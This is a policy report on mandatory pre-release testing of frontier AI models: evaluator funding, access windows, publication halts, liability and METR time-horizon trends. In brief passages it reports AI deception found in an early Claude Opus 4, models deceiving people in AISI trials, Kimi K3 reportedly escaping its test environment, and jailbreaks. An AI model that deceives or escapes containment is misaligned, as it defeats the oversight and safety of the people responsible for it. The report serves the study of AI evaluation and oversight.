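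### What happens when the tester runs late

OpenAI wants the law to give CAISI a fixed period for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the rule only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

Suppose the agency has four teams, and each evaluation occupies one team for the whole of a 30-day limit. The agency can test four models that arrive in a month, but if six arrive, two can legally be released untested. Developers are also likely to be racing to answer one another's launches in a busy month, so the rule would tend to let models through untested when competition was most intense. Developers would have little reason to help speed up a slow evaluation unless the 30 days began only after they had supplied everything the evaluators needed.

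Congress could also easily weaken the rule without repealing it. If it cut the agency's budget, more models would pass by default. Khan estimates that a House draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. That is ten times what the centre gets now, but Khan still expects trouble meeting deadlines if money is short. Running a finished model costs fairly little compared with training one. The expensive parts of testing are secure facilities for classified work and experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

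If a model instead had to wait until the agency finished testing it, a lack of agency funding would in effect create a moratorium, and officials could stop a company by doing nothing. OpenAI's deadline protects developers from both.

Khan suggests either matching the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension works if the overload is temporary. In the example above, another 30 days would let the agency test the two leftover models if only two new ones arrived the next month. But if six models arrived every month, the queue would grow by two each month. By the fourth month, two models a month would again be released untested, and the rest would be released a month later than before. Only more capacity, or a narrower definition of which models need a test, fixes a permanent shortage.

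Under Anthropic's framework, a violation occurs if the independent evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly. The developer therefore bears the risk of delays, and could not lawfully release a model after stalling until the evaluator ran out of time. This requires enough good evaluators, but Khan says a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI barely exists. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government might do better to assess them itself than to build a private industry of certified assessors from scratch.

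OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place. California's law is already in force, while the federal evaluations would depend on methods that nobody has yet developed, including ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress overrode the state laws before the federal evaluations were ready, there could be years with neither. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal regime were at least as strict as its own framework, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says any override should be "surgical".

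### Capture, delay and lost access

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that leading companies want rules that their challengers can't afford to follow. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) shares Oktenli's worry about compliance costs for small developers. Lyons adds that licensing may make the remaining products more alike, because every company has to build to the same requirements.

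Anthropic's thresholds partly address this, since a small company would fall below both the revenue and the spending limits. But Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall, so a small company may one day be able to train one cheaply. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense, though it could cover startups that the present one exempts. Lawmakers may eventually have to choose between exempting small companies and covering every dangerous model.

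The details of Amodei's plan also fit the charge poorly. A company seeking protection would want Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. Amodei opposes overriding state laws in most areas and opposes the lawsuit shield altogether, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI does want state laws on frontier safety overridden, though it too rejects blanket protection from liability.

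*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Yet Parekh reports that within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had endorsed it, while Nvidia's chief executive dissented. The biggest developers could be expected to support a slowdown if they were sincerely worried, but also if they hoped to keep others out, so their support doesn't establish their motives.

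Khan describes a form of capture that is harder to dismiss. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with developers, partly from data they supply. Even if the statute were neutral, the companies could then shape the benchmark used to decide which models count as dangerous. Some of this influence is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan proposes that the agency publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. That would be hard to do for the Trump administration's cyber benchmarks, which it has decided to classify.

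The other common objection is that compulsory testing would cause delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, that the government was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The article argues that officials get blamed when they approve something harmful but rarely when they delay something useful, so they err towards delay. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Slower access to a general-purpose model could hold up work in many fields at once, from medical diagnosis to the repair of software flaws.

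That is a good argument against a "proven safe" standard, but a weaker one against the proposals in the table. A 30-day test would take up roughly 7 to 10 per cent of such a model's life, and less if the developer used the time to prepare its launch. This delay matters, but it is a small fraction of the delays in the drug comparison. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would restrict the use of a model to build its successor, not its public release.

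The same article warns that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could be an unconstitutional "prior restraint" (censorship before publication). This would be a serious problem for any agency that can withhold approval. OpenAI's design mostly avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the developer. Anthropic offers lawmakers a version in which the agency has to sue and a judge decides, with faster procedures for imminent danger.

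Jonathan Reynolds, the UK Business Secretary, warned on 6 December 2026 that a country imposing unilateral rules could lose access to foreign models. Britain is more exposed to this risk than the United States because most of the frontier models that British companies use come from American developers, who could launch late there or not at all. Lyons says that European regulation has already delayed product launches. Britain could reduce the risk by accepting tests that developers already do for AISI or the American government. The risk would rise if Britain asked for something no other country required, such as the power to block a release. Reynolds's warning is therefore a reason to coordinate a mandate with other countries, but it is a much weaker argument against an American mandate.

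### Whether anyone can test a language model as they would a drug

Lyons's more basic objection would apply even if a testing agency were fast, independent and well funded. He draws on a colleague, Bronwyn Howell, to distinguish risk from uncertainty. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its dangers, however complicated, are "bounded and measurable". A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. Testers can estimate the probability of harms they know about, but not of harms nobody has thought of.

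In mathematical terms, a regulator would like to add up every way a product could do harm, multiplying the probability *p* of each by the damage *h* that it would cause:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

If the list is nearly complete, the regulator can compare the total with the product's benefits. Lyons thinks that a language model's list always has important gaps, so the total could be far too low by an unknown amount. He points to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. Developers have full access to their own models but have not eliminated hallucinations after years of work. Certification might reduce some risks, he says, but beyond that it would give people a false sense of security. Oktenli reaches a similar conclusion about open-weight models, but Lyons applies it to all models.

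Drugs are less predictable than Lyons suggests, since some side effects are too rare to appear in trials and emerge only when many more people take the drug. But drugs are still much more predictable than AI models, and a better reply is that a test can serve as a warning, as Ball and Frazier intend, without certifying anything. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals, testers would look for named dangers without having to declare a model safe.

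Lyons's main example supports this reply. He argues that Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, after its own tests revealed the model's hacking skills, shows that no mandate was needed, because companies know their models best and have reputations to protect. But the decision is also evidence that testing a language model before release can find a serious danger in time to act on it. Who should act is still in dispute. One company's responsible decision is weak evidence of what another company would do with the same result, especially if it were behind its competitors and short of money.

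The uncertainty argument is still a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe. It suggests that a testing law should give the government power to act on bad results, and that passing should not give developers immunity.

### Watching models in use

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, starts from the same unpredictability and proposes a safeguard to use alongside testing. In a Fortune essay, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) points out that everybody is capable of crime, yet societies punish people only for what they have done. He wants governments to treat AI similarly, through an "AI Safety Management System" built on continuous evaluation of how systems behave in the real world.

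Stoica argues on practical grounds that a certificate describes a model only at the time of testing. After release, users will connect the model to tools that did not exist then and use it in places the evaluators never considered. He proposes that independent assessors keep monitoring systems after release, with stricter obligations for systems that have more autonomy, users and impact. What is illegal for a person would remain illegal when an AI system does or enables it. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

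The comparison with people leaves out several things. A person can't make thousands of copies of themselves overnight, and fear of prison may not deter software as it deters people. Societies also restrict some capabilities in advance. Stoica mentions driving and medicine, and people have to pass a test before doing either. He accepts a version of this for AI, since he would keep testing before release as a "baseline".

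His disagreement with the supporters of compulsory testing is therefore smaller than the essay's title suggests. They differ mostly on where to focus effort, and the answer depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files, a monitoring system can detect the first few cases, and the developer can correct the fault before it affects many more customers. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first case may be catastrophic, and detecting it afterwards would be little help.

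Monitoring also requires someone who can see what the model is doing and switch it off, as the developer of a closed model usually can. Khan notes that incident reporting fails for open-weight models because the developer cannot observe what happens on other people's computers. Whoever runs the model would have to monitor it themselves, which a criminal would not do.

### Making developers pay for harm

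Lyons would rely on the courts as well as on companies' reputations. If an AI system injures someone, the victim sues, and the case reveals which capability, use or design choice caused the injury. Over time these cases produce industry standards based on experience. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but he thinks it adapts better and is less likely to protect established companies.

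In theory, liability gives a developer the right incentive even if the government does not know which precautions work. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer knows its own model best, so it is well placed to make that comparison.

The theory fails when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removes the danger for $500 million is worth buying. But a developer with total assets of $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would not buy the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, if insurers were willing to cover losses on that scale.

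Victims would also have to prove what happened. After a cyberattack, they may not know who attacked them, let alone which model the attacker used. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care, a court would need to know what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. Khan finds that OpenAI's proposal lacks detail here. It rules out blanket protection but doesn't specify what standard of care applies, who may sue, or whether following the federal rules would be a defence or only evidence of care.

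Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Companies would be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with a testing law. Mowshowitz agrees on this point, though he finds much of Amodei's strategy inadequate. By contrast, Stoica's legal protections would make companies less afraid to disclose incidents but might leave some victims without compensation.

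Testing and liability can strengthen each other. A published test result shows what a developer knew before it released a model, which is often the hardest thing for a victim to prove. A developer that read a warning from CAISSI and released the model anyway would struggle to defend itself in court, so even OpenAI's version, which gives the centre no power to block a release, could have financial consequences. It would be least effective for harms too large for any company to pay for, because liability is also weakest there.

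### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, thinks testing should happen during training, because a model can do harm before its release. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks or months, often giving it access to valuable code and computers. Someone could also steal the model's weights. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, is an example of such harm.

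Proposals for compulsory testing have moved towards covering models before their public release. OpenAI's June blueprint ties its mandatory test to public release, but also calls for periodic outside assessments of security, internal monitoring and the most capable models in internal use. Anthropic's framework requires risk reports to include any internal model that is substantially riskier than those on sale. By November Amodei wanted risk assessments from the start of training, and a power to stop the training.

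Earlier tests create practical difficulties. Developers often add abilities late in training, or by giving a finished model better tools. A reassuring result from an early snapshot may therefore not hold for the product, so evaluators would still need to test the final version. Testing three snapshots as well would mean four evaluations instead of one, which would make the shortage of capacity that Khan worries about much worse. Earlier tests would also increase the risk of theft, because companies would have to let outsiders see their most valuable secrets while those secrets were still worth stealing.

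Evaluators who work inside the company would ease some of this. They would not have to learn each new system from scratch, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They could also study questions that no test of a finished model can answer. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A tester with 30 days' access to the final model could not have found this out.

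## Whether outside testing is being cut back, and what has followed

Critics who say outside testing is shrinking are combining several claims. An evaluator can lose time with a model, depth of access, funding, staff, independence or the freedom to publish, and developers can submit fewer models. In 2026, some of these measures improved and others worsened. Private evaluators fared worse than government ones in some respects and better in others.

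### Time with the model and depth of access

The main evidence that testing windows are getting shorter is Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached a cap on requests.

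Suppose an evaluator can run 20 attempts a day at some attack. Three weeks allow 420 attempts, and if all of them fail, the 3/*n* rule lets the evaluator rule out success rates above about 0.7 per cent. Four days allow only 80 attempts, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above nearly 4 per cent. If four teams share the connection for those four days, each gets 20 attempts and can rule out only rates above roughly 15 per cent. A model that succeeds once in every ten tries would have about a 12 per cent chance of failing all 20.

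The Axios account clearly suggests that outside testing is being cut back, but its evidence is limited. It leaves out how many testers complained, which developers they meant and how long the testing windows used to be. Testers also have an interest in asking for more access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, did speak on the record, and blamed the short windows and limited access on evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill: "you have to stay on their good side". That dependence would also explain why few testers complain publicly.

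Government evaluators seem to have kept better access. The June executive order provides for up to 30 days with a model, although nobody has published how many days reviewers get. In May, developers were still giving CAISI access to models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The best recent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported tests of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI could not have measured this properly if the models had refused to attack. The results show how deep AISI's access was, but not how much time it had before release, because it published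 them after OpenAI had released both models.

Two other agreements also suggest deeper access. The AI Security Institute has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic made its agreement with METR in October. So the July complaints probably reflect a real reduction in access for some private evaluators, but not a general one.

### How many models evaluators see, and the dispute over AISI

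More developers take part than before. The American centre had agreements with two in August 2024 and five in May 2026. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the 2025 to 2026 annual report from DSIT, the British science and technology department that runs it.

An agreement doesn't guarantee that a developer will submit every model, as AISI found in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic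 had declined to submit a model to AISI.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the summer's system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which all listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found. American officials may always have tested first but previously finished early enough for AISI to do its work. Even so, AISI would have less time whenever the American testing was slow.

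The administration soon reversed the request, once again allowing developers to give AISI models before release, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The December results confirm that OpenAI was cooperating with AISI in some form. They provide less evidence about Anthropic, because AISI reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

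This cutback was real, affecting at least three models, but it seems to have lasted only weeks. It also showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of developers, a weakness that earlier arguments about voluntary testing mostly missed. The American government interrupted another country's testing with a request, without changing the law.

Nobody publishes a full list of frontier models showing who tested each one and when, so it is impossible to tell whether the share of models tested before release rose or fell in 2026. The August framework excludes open-weight models, though CAISI and AISI have both tested such models outside the framework.

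### Money and staff

The American centre's basic budget has not been cut. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. It also got a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by adding half of the loan to the annual budget.

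But the centre's work has grown much faster than its budget. It has agreements with more developers than in 2024, and testing an agent on a long task takes far more computing power than asking a model a list of questions. A flat budget therefore pays for less testing per model.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with half the loan | £66 million in 2025/26 (about $89 million), with £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 (about $81 million) |
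| Proposed or promised additions | A bill would authorise $20 million a year in total | An extra £120 million (about $161 million), announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's, as of July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

The Associated Press puts the budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI) at about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both can be right, depending on which budget figures are used. AISI's planned £60 million is about eight times a CAISI budget of $10 million, and AISI's own figure of £66 million is about six times a CAISI budget of $15 million.

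Britain had itself planned a small cut. DSIT's spending plans show AISI's allocation falling by £6 million after 2025/26 and then staying flat until 2029/30. The extra £120 million more than makes up for that, though Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no timeframe for spending it.

The American centre's staffing looks worse than its funding. Its careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September, lists six teams, all marked as not hiring. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had lost people, so the lack of hiring may not mean that the teams are full.

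Many people in Washington want CAISI to have more funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the $20 million bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule limiting how much a bill can authorise kept the figure lower. The shortfall looks more like the result of neglect and slow procedure than of a plan to underfund the centre, though the effect on an understaffed evaluator is much the same.

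### What the public can still read

The clearest cutback is in public reporting. A week after President Trump's June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, says CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

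CAISI has published some work since then. It released its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model that came out after the halt began. In July, it and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 24 November the renamed centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

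But these exceptions concern testing methods and Chinese models. None of them shows how an American frontier model did in a government test, which is what people would most need to know to judge whether voluntary testing works.

In May, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not say how many the centre had published. The number therefore doesn't show that the public was well informed before June, and because it predates the halt, it can't show whether testing slowed down afterwards. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July that testing was continuing. Officials from other agencies can also take part in evaluations and give feedback through a government group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so the people who lost information were mainly outside government.

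Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study them and publish as appropriate.

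Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But AISI publishes its main findings without including instructions for an attack, and the argument doesn't obviously apply to findings about propaganda.

The rules are also secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the August framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

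Two published tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest what readers lose when an evaluator stops publishing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the model could break into a hardened network every time. The two results may be compatible, because the networks differed, AISI's had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models extra starting access. Still, someone who read only the first report would have more confidence in hardened networks than the second justifies.

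### Who runs the American centre

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April 2026, but the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted both, but Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, says nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure. The director of NIST then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

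Meanwhile the White House has taken more control. The Information reported on 12 October that the White House planned to bring over three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described a wider change. Two unnamed former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISSI still reports to the director of NIST.

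A White House official said the October plan was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence, and perhaps more money. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or bury its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because they can no longer compare the centre's public reports with what other evaluators find.

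Cairncross and his office appear in most of these episodes. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. His office asked developers to hold models back from AISI and refused to release the framework documents. The administration seems to want to know what the models can do and to control who else finds out. If it had lost interest in testing, it would have had little reason to do any of this. This approach may give officials good information, but it makes outside testing much less useful to everyone else.

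### Whether test results still affect releases

CAISI has little influence over release decisions, but it isn't clear that it used to have more. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the government acted against Mythos and Fable in June, and when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mostly on a contest between people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, David Sacks and several business leaders.

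Nobody in government or at the companies has ever had a legal duty to follow CAISI's findings, so the events of June show the office's limits in its first serious crisis but don't establish a decline. CAISI has a role in the August framework, but the details are secret.

System cards are another way to judge influence. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities from AISI and none from CAISI, and takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the job. That may be true, given AISI's larger staff, but CAISI may also have reported flaws that the government didn't want developers to publicise.

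Outside testing can change a model before its release. In the best-known example, from May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the finding in the model's system card and released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. More recently, OpenAI said that internal and external testers had tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, and that it fixed the weaknesses they found and then checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked. OpenAI doesn't say which weaknesses the external testers found.

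In both cases the developer changed the model and went ahead with the launch. There is no well-documented case from 2026 in which an outside evaluator's result led a company to cancel or postpone a release. The government held up GPT-5.6, but nobody has shown that a test result was the reason. The Commerce Department acted on the Amazon jailbreak only after Anthropic had launched the two models.

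Developers' own tests have had more visible effects than outside tests, as with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI said Astra, then unreleased, had performed well enough in its preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It had rated earlier models one level lower. Judging by this record, cutting outside testing would probably change few release dates, but it would mean fewer fixes before launch and more reliance on companies to report their own bad results.

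### Whether the cuts have caused harm

No one has publicly traced a cyberattack, injury or other serious harm to an outside test that was shortened or skipped. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the deception of real people in AISI's July trials. Giving testers more time with a finished model would not have prevented either incident, though better-contained tests might have.

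Testing and a public warning did not prevent a reported escape by Kimi K3. In July, CAISI and AISI published their assessment of the model's weak safeguards. In August, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the model escaped from an outside group's test environment and reached the open internet.

The Amazon jailbreak comes closest to a failure that more testing could have prevented. AISI, an outside tester, had examined Fable 5 and found other vulnerabilities. With more time it might have found this one too, but nobody can say how likely that was.

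The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that the cuts are safe. A case is documented only if a victim notices the harm, investigators identify the model behind it, and someone shows that a longer or deeper test would have caught the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a one-in-three chance of success. Then only one case in 27 would be documented. Even if ten such cases had occurred, there would be a 69 per cent chance that none had been documented.

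This reasoning applies to fraud or ordinary hacking, where attackers hide their tools and many victims stay quiet, but much less to a catastrophe, which people would notice and investigate at length. So it is fairly safe to say that reduced testing has not yet led to a disaster. But the publication halt began only in June, and six months is a short time to look for rare events.

Developers could make the question much easier to answer by publishing how many days each outside evaluator had with each model and which version they tested. Researchers could then check whether models with shorter testing periods showed more serious flaws after launch. They would need to account for the possibility that developers allow more time for testing the models they consider most worrying, which could make longer testing look useless or even harmful.

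## Whether tests can be built and run as fast as models improve

Even an evaluator with plenty of money, staff and time needs tests that are hard enough for the model. A test that separated strong models from weak ones last year may now give all of them top marks. Evaluators have to build new tests, run them and establish that the results can be trusted before the models improve again.

### How fast models are improving

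The most widely cited measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), a METR team, introduced it in March 2025. They estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect software and research-engineering tasks. The first set combined two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new, shorter tasks.
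2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates a length.
3. The model attempts the same tasks.
4. The researchers fit a curve to the results, because models succeed less often on longer tasks. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

One way to write the curve is:

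success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, 80 per cent of those that take just under seven hours, and 90 per cent of those that take three hours. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a 27-hour job reliably. The 27 hours are also the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

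In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons multiply by 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months:

| Period | Growth in the horizon |
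|---|---|
| 30 days, the longest review in the June order | 21 per cent |
| 90 days, the longest review in the May draft | 77 per cent |
| Six months | About threefold |
| A year | Tenfold |

A good test can stay useful throughout a 30-day review, since a 27-hour horizon would grow only to about 33 hours in that time. Building the test is harder. If a team spends a year making tasks that match today's best models, the finished tasks will be a tenth as long as they need to be. Tasks that match the models of that time would each take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

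These projections assume that the doubling time is right and will stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. A change of that size would make a year's growth eightfold or thirteenfold instead of tenfold. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than METR estimates, and horizons are growing faster than it reports.

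The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Models therefore progressed from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early growth somewhat less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

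Other skills may not be improving as quickly as programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April and found a clear speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. On those three, progress was two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI warns that progress may be slower on other work. Much of what evaluators need to know about biology, for example, is hard to mark automatically.

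*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further and argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what models do in real jobs. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap is growing. If Naam is right, evaluators have more time than the table suggests to prepare for AI that can do most of a researcher's job. This is less reassuring for hacking, which is more like the benchmark tasks than like messy office work because an intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

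### What it costs to compare models with people

Comparing models with people costs more when the tasks are longer. Suppose an evaluator wants 100 tasks, has three people attempt each one, and pays each person $100 an hour. The total would be $30,000 for one-hour tasks and $810,000 for 27-hour tasks. If the tasks that models can complete become ten times longer in a year, the next set would cost $8.1 million, about four-fifths of CAISSI's basic annual budget.

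The real cost could be higher, because some people give up or fail and the evaluator has to find replacements. It could also be lower, because not every task needs to be as long as the horizon, though the evaluator needs a good number of tasks near and above that length to find where the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. Hiring more people also can't shorten the work much, since a 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven weeks.

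Evaluators can save money by guessing how long a task would take, but this can make their results less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described an example in March from METR, where Ajeya Cotra works. METR had few very long tasks, and many of those had guessed times. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gain that takes models about 13 months at the November rate. The test could therefore hardly distinguish the newest model from one a year ahead or behind.

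Cotra's forecasts show how confusing such results can be. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within two months, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made that guess look far too low. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, and METR was using different tasks by then, so it is hard to say whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this problem in a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study that they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk doing them without it. The trial therefore missed the work on which AI helped most, and probably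 understated the effect. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time they spend on any one task a less meaningful measure. METR now considers the method unreliable.

### Tests that run out

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but in its winter progress report it described even the expanded set as "nearly saturated".

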